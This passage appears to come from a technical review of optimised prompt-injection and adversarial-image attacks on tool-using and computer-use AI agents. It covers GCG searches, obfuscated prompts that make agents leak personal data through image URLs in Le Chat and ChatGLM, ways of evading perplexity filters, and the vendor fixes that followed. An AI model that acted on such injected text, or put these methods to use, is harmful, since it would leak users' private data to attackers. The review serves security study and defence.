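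| Random orders | orderGCG | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

Going back to plain GCG weakened the attack far more than going back to a fixed order, even though GCG had five times as many candidates per text to keep the amount of computation similar.

In the same tests, Neural Exec, which Wang and colleagues ran with plain GCG and one fixed order, scored 7.1% on reviews, 36.5% on news and 20.5% on retrieved passages. Random orders therefore seem to have helped plain GCG as well, by about 21 to 35 percentage points, compared with 8 to 13 points for orderGCG. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Neural Exec, because Pasquini and colleagues varied the surrounding text throughout their own search.

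ObliInjection's near-perfect scores also come from an easy goal. The attack had to make the model write a short fixed sentence, such as a claim that the product is useless, and any output containing the keyword "useless" counted as a success. A working tool call has to be much more exact, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same method would produce one. The searches took fairly little compute, with most models needing under four hours on one A100 card and Llama-4-17B about 13 hours on two H200 cards.

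A further experiment supports leaving the instruction readable. ObliInjection succeeded 99.0% of the time on reviews with the instruction in the middle and optimised tokens on both sides, but only 80.2% of the time when the search could choose every token. The freer search could in principle find the same text, including the instruction, so its best possible attack is at least as good. Its lower score reflects how hard it is to find good text by swapping tokens, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe.

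### GCG against tool-using agents

Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on agents that have to complete real tool calls. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four settings, which gives 80 pairs. The attack text has 15 optimised tokens before the readable goal and 15 after it, a layout similar to Neural Exec's. Each search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, so one run tested about 205,000 versions of the attack text.

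In the email and calendar setting, splitting the 30 tokens across both sides of the goal succeeded in about 14% of attempts on Qwen3-4B. Putting them all before the goal succeeded in about 8%, and putting them all after it in about 3%.

The GCG success rates on Qwen3-4B given earlier, 23.0% for single-task and 24.1% for task-universal text, are averages over all 80 pairs. A plain command with no optimised text worked about 25% of the time in the Slack setting, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two, for an average of roughly 11%. GCG therefore about doubled the success rate. Jailbreak studies often report rates above 80%, and Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the precision that tool calls require.

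In one successful attack, the user asked who was invited to a calendar event, and the injection was in the event's data. Most of the optimised text was noise, but one fragment resembled an announcement that an email was about to be sent. The agent then replied that it would send the attacker's email. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the search had found wording associated with the intention to use a tool. The loss did not reward readable text, so the search presumably kept this wording because it lowered the loss.

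A single-task search took about 1.5 hours on an H200 card, and a task-universal one took about 21.9 hours because it had to score every candidate on 18 training cases. The universal search still took less GPU time overall, with about 88 hours for four runs, compared with about 480 hours for four single-task runs on each of the 80 pairs. But the universal GCG text was noticeably less successful on tasks outside its training set, which Hofer and colleagues take as a sign that it had partly adapted to the training cases.

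### Do the gradients do the work?

GCG's advantage is supposed to come from the gradient, which picks out promising token swaps from millions of possible ones. Hofer and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B in the Slack and email settings by comparing GCG with an otherwise identical version that chose replacement tokens at random. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for GCG, and its Success@4 was about 67%, compared with 50%.

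This is good evidence that the gradient shortlist added little in this experiment. Judging from the toy example, the gradient estimates may be so poor that a shortlist based on them is not much better than a random sample, and it may keep returning the search to the same few tokens. Hofer and colleagues similarly suggest that the loss is too irregular for local gradients to be a useful guide. They also cite work on jailbreaks in which a search without gradients matched gradient-based methods.

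The result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, two of the four settings and a fixed budget of 800 steps, so it does not show that random proposals are better in general. The target was also a short promise to act, which many different texts might produce. The exact calls that Fu and colleagues needed are longer and leave less room for error, so good swaps may be rarer and the gradient's rough guidance more useful. Repeating the test with that kind of target would tell us more about attacks that leak data.

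A search with random proposals still scores each candidate by the probability of the target output, which an attacker who sees only the model's answers can't compute. But an attacker who has those probabilities may not need the weights. Each step also takes less compute because it skips the gradient calculation.

ObliInjection's results are consistent with this. All its versions used gradients to shortlist tokens, and the largest differences between them came from how the search scored and kept candidates. In the random-proposal test, four separate runs together compromised about twice as many cases as the average single run. Hofer and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain more from varied restarts than from a longer search on one text.

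### From tokens back to text

GCG produces a list of tokens, but an attacker has to plant text in an email or a web page. When the agent reads that text, its tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) may split it into different tokens from the ones GCG chose. For example, the search might choose the token "under" followed by the token "stand". Together they spell "understand", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. The model then receives a sequence that the search never scored, and the attack can fail even though the original sequence had a low loss.

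Hofer and colleagues handle this by converting each candidate into text and back into tokens, and discarding it if the tokens change. Checking only the optimised tokens would still miss problems at the edges, where the last token may merge with the first letters of the text that follows. An attacker who knows the surrounding text can include it in the check, but one who plants a sentence for others to copy can't know what text will surround it.

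Software that handles the attack text before it reaches the model can also alter or remove characters. Hofer and colleagues allowed only printable ASCII characters (the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation) so that the text would stay intact in the data formats that tools use. Fu and colleagues excluded tokens that turn into an unrecognisable symbol, as well as the chat template's control tokens, because these could behave unpredictably in a commercial product.

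Pasquini and colleagues likewise barred exact copies of the template's tags, expecting applications to filter them out. They note that an attacker who knows an application doesn't filter them could drop these limits and build a stronger trigger.

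## Prompts and images whose effect people cannot see

Gradient searches often produce text that looks like noise, which is sometimes what the attacker wants. Fu and colleagues call a prompt obfuscated if a person cannot tell what it does by reading it and has to run it to find out. Images can hide an attack even more easily, because nobody can tell by looking at a photograph what it will make a model do.

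### Hidden from whom?

Obfuscation helps an attacker only if someone or something would otherwise stop the attack. A job applicant who pastes in a prompt from a sharing site would presumably refuse a readable request to send her phone number to a stranger, but she cannot see that a jumble of characters has the same effect. The jumble may not even look odd to her, because people already share machine-tuned prompts online for harmless purposes.

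The prompt in that example is well disguised, but Fu and colleagues admit that it seems to hint at its purpose once the reader knows what that purpose is. They picked an attacker's domain that doesn't look like a web address, which removes one clue a careful reader might have caught.

A filter is software that checks text before the model receives it. It looks for different things than a person does, so text that gets past a person can be easier for a filter to catch. A filter for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would probably miss a jumble of characters, but a filter for improbable text would flag it immediately.

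Often nobody checks what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to summarise new emails, the agent reads an attacker's message before the user does, and the user may never open it. Obfuscation then helps the attacker little, except perhaps against someone who investigates later. It also has a drawback, since Wang and colleagues found that their search did better when it left the instruction readable.

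### Restricting the vocabulary

Fu and colleagues control obfuscation through the vocabulary rather than through a term in the loss they minimise. A vocabulary mask removes chosen tokens from the replacements that GCG considers at each step. Masking every English word leaves words from languages such as Russian, Chinese and Hindi, along with special Unicode characters. An attacker could just as easily allow only Chinese characters.

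The mask applies only to replacements, so English words from the starting instruction can remain in the finished prompt if the search never swaps them out. When a finished prompt still revealed too much, the researchers replaced the telltale words with punctuation by hand and ran the search again from the edited prompt.

They did this with a prompt that made Mistral-Nemo leak personal information. The first version produced correct call syntax in 97.2% of local tests. The hand edit cut that rate to 0%, and the second search raised it to 100%. The share of leaked terms that were real personal data also rose, from 54.3% for the first version to 79.8% after the second search. The telltale words had evidently been essential to the first prompt, but the search found less readable tokens that had the same effect.

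### Measuring how improbable a text is

Fu and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how well a prompt is disguised. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens it is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

The sum resembles the loss used in the attack, but it covers the tokens of the prompt rather than those of the tool call the attacker wants. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50, which is the same uncertainty as in a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

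Fu and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama-3.1-70B, on which ordinary prose scores below 10. For a prompt that makes Mistral-Nemo fetch an image, the search raised perplexity from 348 to 5,413. For one that makes GLM-4 open a web address, it raised perplexity from 267 to 39,211. A typical token in the final GLM-4 prompt had a probability of about 1 in 39,000, compared with more than 1 in 10 for ordinary prose.

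The starting texts already scored far above prose, partly because the researchers had padded them with punctuation. But the hand-written instructions they used for comparison also scored between 110 and 616. Short, unusual commands are probably hard to predict because the model has little earlier text to use.

Perplexity is an imperfect proxy for obfuscation because it doesn't measure whether a person can work out what a text does. A list of part numbers has high perplexity but hides nothing. A Russian sentence may have low perplexity under a multilingual model even though most English speakers can't understand it.

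### Why models act on such text

A model can assign a prompt an extremely low probability and still respond to it predictably. The probability of the prompt, $P(x)$, and the probability of the tool call given the prompt, $P(y \mid x)$, are separate quantities, and the search is designed to raise only the second. This explains how such prompts can exist, but not which features of them the model responds to. Fu and colleagues demonstrate the effect but do not propose a mechanism.

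Some of the original meaning probably survives in fragments. That would fit with the hints a reader can find in hindsight, the difficulty Fu and colleagues had when they started from meaningless strings, and the readable fragment in Hofer and colleagues' email attack. A model trained on many languages may also understand foreign words that the user can't read, so some of these prompts may be fairly plain instructions to the model, written in pieces of several languages.

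This is still conjecture. Someone could test it by removing fragments one at a time and measuring how the probability of the call changes.

### Blocking high-perplexity input

One proposed defence rejects any input whose perplexity exceeds a set limit. This works only if attacks exceed the limit and harmless inputs stay below it.

The twelve published optimised text prompts score between 1,905 and 56,927, so a limit of 1,000 would block all of them. It would also let through every hand-written instruction in the same experiments. One of these made Mistral-Nemo write correct call syntax in 86% of local tests, compared with 90.0% for the optimised prompt with the same purpose. The optimised prompt was better at choosing what to leak: GPT-4o found important information in its output 83.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the hand-written instruction. But an attacker whose optimised prompt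 is blocked could use plain English instead and still get a working call most of the time.

A much lower perplexity limit would catch the readable instructions too, but also harmless text. Fu and colleagues cite research showing that benign, automatically tuned prompts can have high perplexity. Their own hand-written instructions suggest that an ordinary short command might also exceed a strict limit.

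The filter's designer also has to choose how much text to score at once. Suppose a web page of 1,000 tokens contains a 30-token attack with a perplexity of 5,413, while the rest of the page scores 10. The whole page scores only about 12. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the attack, but it would also flag product codes, tables and foreign names.

An attacker who knows about the filter could add perplexity to the loss to find text that scores low. Fu and colleagues argue that low-perplexity text can still be obfuscated, though none of their own prompts is an example. Lowering perplexity would probably make most attacks easier to read. A filter might therefore protect the job applicant, who looks at what she pastes, but do much less for someone whose agent reads email unattended.

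### Gradient descent on pixels

Gradient descent works on pixels directly, but attackers often limit how far each value may move, to keep the picture looking normal. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a standard form of the problem, which in the notation used so far is:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(v+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

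Here $v$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the set of changes to it, $F$ is the model and $y$ is the output the attacker wants. The term $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any colour value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each one change by up to 16. If a step would take a value from its original 120 to 140, the search reduces it to 136.

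Researchers used altered images to attack tool use as early as 2023, in Bailey and colleagues' work on image hijacks and in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models with Visual Adversarial Examples*, by Fu and several others who later worked on the text attacks. Fu and colleagues returned to images in 2024 and cited *Misusing Tools* for a way to keep the altered image closer to the original, by penalising visible changes in the loss. They left the penalty out because it can weaken the attack and lengthen the search, and because they aimed to hide the image's effect rather than the noise.

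Six images were altered to attack PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input). The user types their own question alongside the image, so the attack has to work whatever they ask. In training, 85% of the questions related to the image and the rest did not.

The six images produced correct call syntax in 82.0% to 87.8% of trials. Their structural similarity to the originals ranged from 0.583 to 0.785, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the changes were substantial. The noise was hardest to spot in a picture of doughnuts, where the dotted frosting and blurred background hid it. All the tests were local because Fu and colleagues found no commercial image-reading agent that had both a general web tool and a closely related open model small enough for their hardware.

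### Images on an agent's screen

Computer-use agents work from screenshots, so an attacker's image can reach the model without the user uploading it. The image might be an advertisement, a product photo or a social media post. This attack is harder than one on a chat agent because the image fills only part of the screen and other software processes the screenshot before the model receives it.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision that operate a Windows computer by writing short programs. Each altered image covered about a seventh of the screen, in either the desktop background or a social media post. The researchers designed each image to make the agent write one of two complete programs, which were 33 and 52 tokens long. One program overloaded the computer's memory, and the other opened a website the attacker had chosen.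 Hofer and colleagues had got better results with text by targeting the agent's promise to act, but Aichberger and colleagues targeted the exact program because agents that were only steered towards the goal often failed to write working code.

Images optimised for one user request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. With new requests on the same screenshot, success rates ranged from 31% to 100%. The attack never worked on new screenshots. Optimising an image over every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, instead of 600 to 3,000. The resulting images worked on new requests and new screenshots every time when the model always chose its most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled.

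Success fell again in a more realistic test, where the agent had to open the browser and find the social media site before it saw the image. The two attacks worked 67% and 42% of the time on new screenshots when the model chose its most probable token.

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack succeeds at each stage from the model's output to its effect on the computer. The attack images appeared on web pages that the agent visited during a harmless task, and were meant to make it open a terminal and type a command, such as one that copies a private key. Across 600 runs on five open models, the model output the target text in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

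The rate of completed attacks differed greatly between models. Qwen3.5-4B carried out the attack in 55.8% of runs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text every time but never completed an attack, often because it clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. UI-TARS was therefore the safest of the five models on this test, although a study that counted only the models' output would rank it as the most vulnerable.

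These images were also very sensitive to position. In a separate check, one image worked at the text level in 11 of 12 tests at the position where Liu and colleagues had trained it, but in none of 96 tests at eight nearby positions. Vision-language models typically divide an image into a grid of small squares, so moving the altered region probably changes how its noise is spread across them.

### Training for a changing page

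A more recent attack gets around this by varying the page during the search. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, attacked agents that choose among similar listings on shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home-service sites. The attacker supplies the picture for one listing and wants the agent to pick that listing. This is a near-target attack, since the agent would have picked a listing anyway.

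The agent's software labels each item on the page, and the model replies with the label of the item to click. If the attacker's listing moves from third place to fifth, its label may change, and an image trained to produce the old label would then promote a competitor. Han and colleagues therefore moved the altered image around the page during the search, changed the listings beside it, and updated the target label each time.

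They also examined the agent's code and found that it typically extracts the label and the action from the reply and discards the explanation around them. Restricting the loss to the parts the code uses cut the average target from 88.0 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Fu and colleagues had weighted the opening syntax of a call for a similar reason, but this method drops the unused tokens from the loss.

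The 91.9% success rate was measured on page layouts the search had already used. On new layouts, success fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for three of the four kinds of site and by 5 to 8 points for home-service sites, where the pictures are smaller. The tests included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the attack. The researchers let one of the agents, SeeAct, run tasks to the end, and in 86.9% of cases it completed the purchase or booking with the attacker's listing. They swapped the picture inside their own browser, so no real site or seller was affected.

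Han and colleagues measured how well a site could remove the attack by processing every product picture. Accuracy here means the agent's success on the same tasks without the attack, all of which it had originally completed.

| Treatment of the pictures | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
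| Random noise, up to 8 levels | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise, up to 16 levels | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Blurring does not harm the agent's normal work here, but it leaves most of the attack's effect intact. Noise strong enough to halve that effect also ruins much of the agent's normal work. Choosing the limit for a perplexity filter involves a somewhat similar trade-off. Part of the damage may come from the models themselves. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that even natural noise in a screenshot can make models misidentify buttons and click the wrong one.

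Replacing the short labels with random six-character codes worked far better against the attack, cutting its success rate on retail sites from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the agents' accuracy without an attack fell to 15.9%, because these models were very bad at using the codes. Han and colleagues suggest that training might restore the accuracy, though they don't know whether the codes would still protect the agents afterwards.

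### Transfer between vision-language models

To test whether their images transfer, Han and colleagues froze each one after the search and showed it to agents built on other models. The table gives six of their ten pairings.

| Optimised on | Tested on | Relationship | Loss on the wanted command | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | Same lineage | 0.115 | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | Same lineage | 0.113 | 92.5% |
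| LLaVA-v1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Same lineage | 0.184 | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | OpenFlamingo | Different architecture | 0.392 | 23.8% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.6 | Different architecture | 0.733 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.5 | Different architecture | 0.880 | 4.5% |

The attack had high success rates between models of the same lineage, probably because they largely share the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. It mostly failed between architectures, but in every pairing the altered image made the attacker's command more likely than the original picture did. For the last pair in the table, the loss fell from 1.287 to 0.880, which was rarely enough to change the agent's choice.

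Aichberger and colleagues found that transfer can fail even within one model family. They optimised a single image on three Llama 3.2 Vision models at once, and it worked on each of them at least 92% of the time. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter base model, even though the three included the instruction-tuned version of that model. As in the tests across architectures, the image made the target output slightly more likely, but not enough for the model to produce it.

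The two results may differ because the attacks needed the model to write different things. Han and colleagues needed a click on one of a few listings, so a modest shift in probability could decide the outcome. Aichberger and colleagues needed an exact 33-token program, and one wrong token counted as a failure. Transfer rates from experiments with looser goals are therefore a poor guide to tool misuse. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026), for example, tests transfer between three older open models by checking replies with toxic-language classifiers, which many different replies could trigger.

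Aichberger and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which adversarial images failed to carry over to new models. One covered models that attach a ready-made image encoder to a language model, and the other covered models that process images and text together from the start. An attacker can partly make up for this by optimising one image on several popular open models. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents reach hundreds of millions of users, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of machines.

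There is much less evidence on closed commercial models. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on vision-language models, includes tests on six black-box and nine white-box models. Success varied widely by attack and model, and one method was particularly effective against two of the black-box models but less effective against the white-box ones. Because the dataset combines several attack strategies, its results don't show whether small pixel changes in particular transfer. The image attacks on tool use and computer-use agents described here were all run on open models, so it is unclear how well they would work against a commercial agent whose image encoder the attacker has never had access to.

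## The tests on Le Chat and ChatGLM

An attack on a commercial agent is harder to prepare than one on a laboratory model, partly because the attacker doesn't know what instructions and software the company has put around the model. In 2024, Fu and colleagues tested text prompts they had optimised on open models against two commercial products, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGLM. The prompts made both products write correct tool calls most of the time, but the amount of the user's data in those calls varied far more.

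### Choosing the products

The researchers looked for products that met three conditions. The company had to have released an open model from the same family as the product's model, so that the researchers had a surrogate on which to search for attack prompts. The surrogate had to fit on the few graphics cards they had available. The agent also needed a general way to contact web addresses.

Le Chat and ChatGLM met all three. The surrogates were Mistral-Nemo for Le Chat and GLM-4-9B for ChatGLM. The team did not know which weights the products ran, but thought it reasonable to assume they were not too different from the open releases. The results table labels Le Chat "LeChat Nemo", so its match may have been very close.

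Meta's chat agent failed the second condition because its software removed any web address the model wrote, although Meta had published the weights of the underlying model, Llama 3.1. The team therefore built its own agent on Llama-3.1-70B, and the Llama results don't show whether the attacks transfer to a product.

Web addresses were the obvious channel because most of the agents the team surveyed had a tool for visiting them. All the published product tests used the image fetch. The team also optimised prompts for ChatGLM's browser tool but reported only local results for them.

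### Two kinds of data to steal

One set of prompts had to leak salient words, meaning words that reveal the conversation's topic to the attacker. The researchers took their training conversations from the start of ShareGPT, a collection of about 53,000 chats from late 2022 and early 2023, and skipped obvious low-quality ones such as bare greetings. They tested on 100 conversations from the end of the collection.

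The other set had to leak personal data, such as names, phone numbers, addresses and passport numbers, along with some context about what the user was doing. The conversations used for this came from WildChat, a 2024 collection. The researchers found 49 conversations about jobs, visas and other applications that contained personal data, and replaced any blanked-out details with invented ones. They used 25 for testing and the rest for training. The test conversations contained an average of 7.4 pieces of personal data each.

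### How the team scored a run

The most important measure was whether the reply contained a tool call with the right syntax. The other measures described what the call would have sent.

For salient words, precision is the share of leaked words that also appear in the conversation. The program first reduced words to their stems, so that "ran" would match "run", but it missed some pairs, such as "irritation" and "irritated", so the true precision is probably somewhat higher than reported.

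For personal data, precision is the share of leaked terms that are personal data from the conversation, and recall is the share of the conversation's personal data that the call leaked. If a call sends a name, a phone number and the phrase "applying for US visa", precision is two thirds because the phrase counts as context, even though the attacker wanted all three.

Precision and recall cover only the runs with a correct call, so a prompt that rarely works can still score well on both. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether each call contained anything useful, and counted a failed call as a no. They found GPT-4o's judgements unreliable and treated them as secondary.

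The team ran each test conversation three times on the open models but only once on the products, because the products allowed only about 35 of these conversations a day. A program entered the conversations through the products' web pages. Two of the 100 ShareGPT conversations were left out because the products marked them as harmful.

### Salient words

The table compares each prompt's results on its surrogate with its results on the product.

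| Tested on | Correct call | Precision | Useful content, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (local) | 90.0% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| Le Chat | 84.7% | 70.1% | 66.3% |
| GLM-4-9B (local) | 89.6% | 77.1% | 71.0% |
| ChatGLM | 99.0% | 62.5% | 59.2% |

The attacks still usually produced correct tool calls on Le Chat and ChatGLM. Le Chat wrote a correct call in 83 of 98 conversations, five points below the local rate. With so few runs, that drop could easily be chance. ChatGLM wrote a correct call in 97 of 98, a higher rate than its surrogate's.

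The content of the calls got worse on both products, with precision falling by 17 points on Le Chat and 15 on ChatGLM. Fu and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease that is "not significant", but it seems more than slight. They suggest that it happened because their training conversations contained only plain-text replies, while the products often answered with code blocks, search results and generated plots.

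By GPT-4o's judgement, Le Chat leaked something useful in 65 conversations and ChatGLM in 58, though ChatGLM would look more vulnerable if we counted only correct calls.

The five optimised prompts the team tried on Le Chat and ChatGLM had perplexity scores between 5,413 and 15,877, so neither product seems to have had a strict perplexity filter.

### Personal data on Le Chat

For personal data, the team also tried a hand-written prompt on the products. It asked for the same information in plain English, so comparing it with the optimised prompt is the best available test of what the search added. The last column below is the rate of correct calls multiplied by recall.

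| Prompt | Tested on | Correct call | Precision | Recall | Share of personal data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Mistral-Nemo (local) | 100% | 79.8% | 47.0% | 47% |
| Optimised | Le Chat | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% | 41% |
| Hand-written | Mistral-Nemo (local) | 40.0% | 85.4% | 51.0% | 20% |
| Hand-written | Le Chat | 44.0% | 80.2% | 48.2% | 21% |

The multiplication is needed because a failed call leaks nothing, and recall leaves those failures out. For Le Chat it gives:

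$$1.00 \times 0.412 \approx 0.41 \qquad\qquad 0.440 \times 0.482 \approx 0.21$$

In a typical conversation with 7.4 pieces of personal data, the optimised prompt would therefore leak about three and the hand-written one about one and a half.

The optimised prompt has this advantage only because it is more reliable. It produced a correct call in all 25 conversations, while the hand-written prompt did so in only 11, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When the hand-written prompt did produce a call, it included slightly more of the personal data and fewer irrelevant terms than the optimised prompt's calls.

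I wouldn't conclude from this that optimisation made extraction worse. The hand-written prompt's precision and recall come from only 11 conversations, which may have been the easy ones. Fu and colleagues similarly warn that, in their local tests on salient words, precision isn't comparable between prompts with very different rates of correct calls. Scoring both prompts on the same 11 conversations would be fairer. The results do show that the search made calls reliable, but I see no sign that it improved extraction.

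The size of the gain also depends on the hand-written prompt used for comparison, and the team tried only one on the products. On the local Mistral-Nemo, that prompt produced a correct call in 40.0% of tests. Nearly the same instruction with a few exclamation marks added reached 77.2%; the team had used this version as a starting text for the search. If it had produced correct calls at the same rate on Le Chat, and had matched the plain prompt's recall there, it would have leaked about 37% of the personal data, compared with 41% for the optimised prompt. A patient person might therefore have closed much of the gap by hand, without gradients, although the resulting prompt would still have been readable.

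The perfect score also calls for some caution, because a prompt that works 89% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 25 runs. The team also ran the optimised prompt on the 98 ShareGPT conversations, which were general chats not chosen for personal data. Le Chat wrote a correct call in 90.8% of them, but GPT-4o found useful content in only 35.7%. So the prompt usually triggers a call even when the conversation contains little worth stealing.

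### Correct calls without the data

The results for personal data on ChatGLM were much less orderly. The team tried two optimised prompts there, labelled A and B in the table.

| Prompt | Tested on | Correct call | Precision | Recall | Share of personal data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised A | GLM-4-9B (local) | 92.0% | 48.1% | 22.0% | 20% |
| Optimised A | ChatGLM | 96.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
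| Optimised B | GLM-4-9B (local) | 90.1% | 39.3% | 16.8% | 15% |
| Optimised B | ChatGLM | 92.0% | 34.7% | 63.0% | 58% |
| Hand-written | GLM-4-9B (local) | 52% | 71.7% | 61.0% | 32% |
| Hand-written | ChatGLM | 40.0% | 89.1% | 48.1% | 19% |

Prompt A made ChatGLM write a syntactically correct call in 24 of 25 conversations, one of the highest rates in the study. None of those calls contained personal data, because each sent only a single term from the prompt itself.

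Prompt B leaked almost four times as much on the product as on the surrogate. Its low precision means the personal data came mixed with a lot of other text. Going by the averages, a call would contain between four and five pieces of personal data among about 13 terms. Some of the rest was probably context the attacker also wanted, since GPT-4o found useful context in 88.0% of conversations.

An attacker could not have predicted any of this from the local tests. On the surrogate, prompt A did better than prompt B on every measure in the table, and the hand-written prompt leaked more than either. An attacker who chose prompt A over prompt B because of those results, and planted only that one, would have received empty requests from nearly every victim.

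Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind ChatGLM was much larger than GLM-4-9B and substantially different. That could explain why prompt B did better, as a larger model may be better at picking out personal details, but it doesn't easily explain why prompt A failed completely. One possibility, apparently untested, is that the two parts of the attack depend on the model in different ways. Both prompts still contain the opening of the attacker's image address in readable form, so almost any capable model could copy it. The request to select personal data is largely scrambled, and the scrambled text may have worked only on the model used in the search.

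The 100% figure reported for ChatGLM with the hand-written prompt can't be right as described. It is supposed to be the share of conversations in which GPT-4o found useful context, but only 40.0% of those runs produced a correct call, and the team counts any run without one as a no.

### The "nearly 80%" success rate

The paper's abstract describes the attack on personal data in Le Chat and reports a "nearly 80% success rate in an end-to-end evaluation". A later list of contributions gives 80% as the precision. However, the optimised prompt's precision was 70.4% on Le Chat and 79.8% on the local Mistral-Nemo, so the abstract appears to present the local result as the product's. The product tables are identical in the version dated 19 October 2024 and an undated draft by Fu and colleagues, so a later correction in either of them doesn't explain the mismatch.

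Precision measures how much of the leaked text was personal data, not how often the attack worked, so "success rate" is also a misleading name for it. On Le Chat, the success rate was 100% if success means a correct call, and the average share of personal data leaked was about 41%. The only result near 80% on Le Chat itself is the hand-written prompt's precision.

### From open weights to harm

The experiment is meant to show that publishing a model's weights can put the users of a commercial product at risk. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

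1. An open model exists that is similar to the one in the product.
2. A search on the open model finds a prompt that works there.
3. The prompt still works on the product.
4. A victim's agent reads the prompt in a conversation that contains private data.
5. The agent's runtime executes the call that the model writes.

If all five hold, private data reaches the attacker. If any one of them fails, this route is closed.

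The experiment measured how well the search works on open models and how well the resulting prompts work on products. The evidence for the search is fairly strong, with twelve published prompts on three models. Evidence for transfer to products is more limited because it comes from five optimised prompts on two products, with one run per conversation.

The tests on the two products also measured somewhat different things. If Le Chat ran Mistral-Nemo or something very close to it, the prompts had to work with Mistral's interface and instructions, but not really on a new model. ChatGLM was probably the harder test, and there the tool calls transferred in all three cases and the data theft in two. Neither test shows how the prompts fare on models with no such relationship, and the team accepts that transfer may not be possible when a product has no similar open model.

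The team required each product to have a similar open model, so we can't tell from the experiment how many other products have one. They argued only that many real products started from open models.

The researchers entered the prompts themselves, so the tests involved no real victims. They suggest that a prompt could reach a user through a prompt marketplace, a social media post that dares people to try it, a web page or an email. They did not measure how many people would paste in a paragraph of apparent nonsense, which is probably the step most likely to fail in the marketplace version of the attack. A web page or an email would avoid that step, but the product tests placed the prompt in the user's own message, and a model may give less weight to text that arrives through a tool. Cluley (2024) accordingly wrote in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*, a news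 report for the security company Bitdefender, that the flaw "could have allowed" theft.

The team showed that the runtime executes the call, but did not measure how often it does so. A screenshot from Le Chat captures one complete attack. The published rates come from checking the text of the replies, not from counting requests at the attacker's server. Correct text does not always trigger a request, because the products occasionally put it inside a code block, where it is displayed and not fetched. The team counted those cases as failures.

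Meta's software blocked this last step by deleting the address before anything could fetch it. This protected Meta's users from this particular leak, even though Llama's weights were public and the search found prompts that worked about 80% of the time on the team's own Llama agent.

Other researchers may not have checked the results on the two products. Promptfoo's *Agent Tool Misuse Attacks*, a vendor's catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists the attack as reported in the original paper and says "independent reproduction is not documented". The catalogue classes the attacker's access as black-box, which is correct for the products but not for the surrogate models.

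### Disclosure and the vendors' responses

Fu and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Mistral's staff replied promptly and rated it medium severity. On 13 September, Mistral stopped Le Chat from displaying external images, and the researchers confirmed that the fix worked.

The fix changes the runtime rather than the model, so Le Chat's model could presumably still be made to write the same text, but the user's browser would no longer fetch anything. This also protects users against hand-written versions of the attack. The software developer Simon Willison approved of the fix and wrote in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024) that all chat interfaces should lock down Markdown images in this way. He considered the disguise the new part of the work, since people already knew that images could leak data.

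ChatGLM's developers were harder to reach. Fu and colleagues first reported the problem to them on 18 September and then tried several other channels. In the undated draft, they say none of these attempts had succeeded. By the 19 October version, the ChatGLM team had just told them it had begun working on the problem. The paper, which prints the optimised prompts in full, therefore came out a month after the first report and before the researchers knew of any fix for ChatGLM.

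## Searching with attacker models and reinforcement learning

An attacker who can only query a commercial agent can't compute the loss that guides GCG. They see the agent's reply and perhaps its tool calls, and most early attempts fail in ways that look alike. To deal with this, researchers mainly have a second language model, the attacker model, write the injections. Some let it revise its attempts after reading the agent's response, while others train it by reinforcement learning to write better injections from the start.

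### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a jailbreaking method that Hofer and colleagues adapted to agents in their AgentDojo study. It uses an attacker model, the agent under attack, and a judge model that scores the results.

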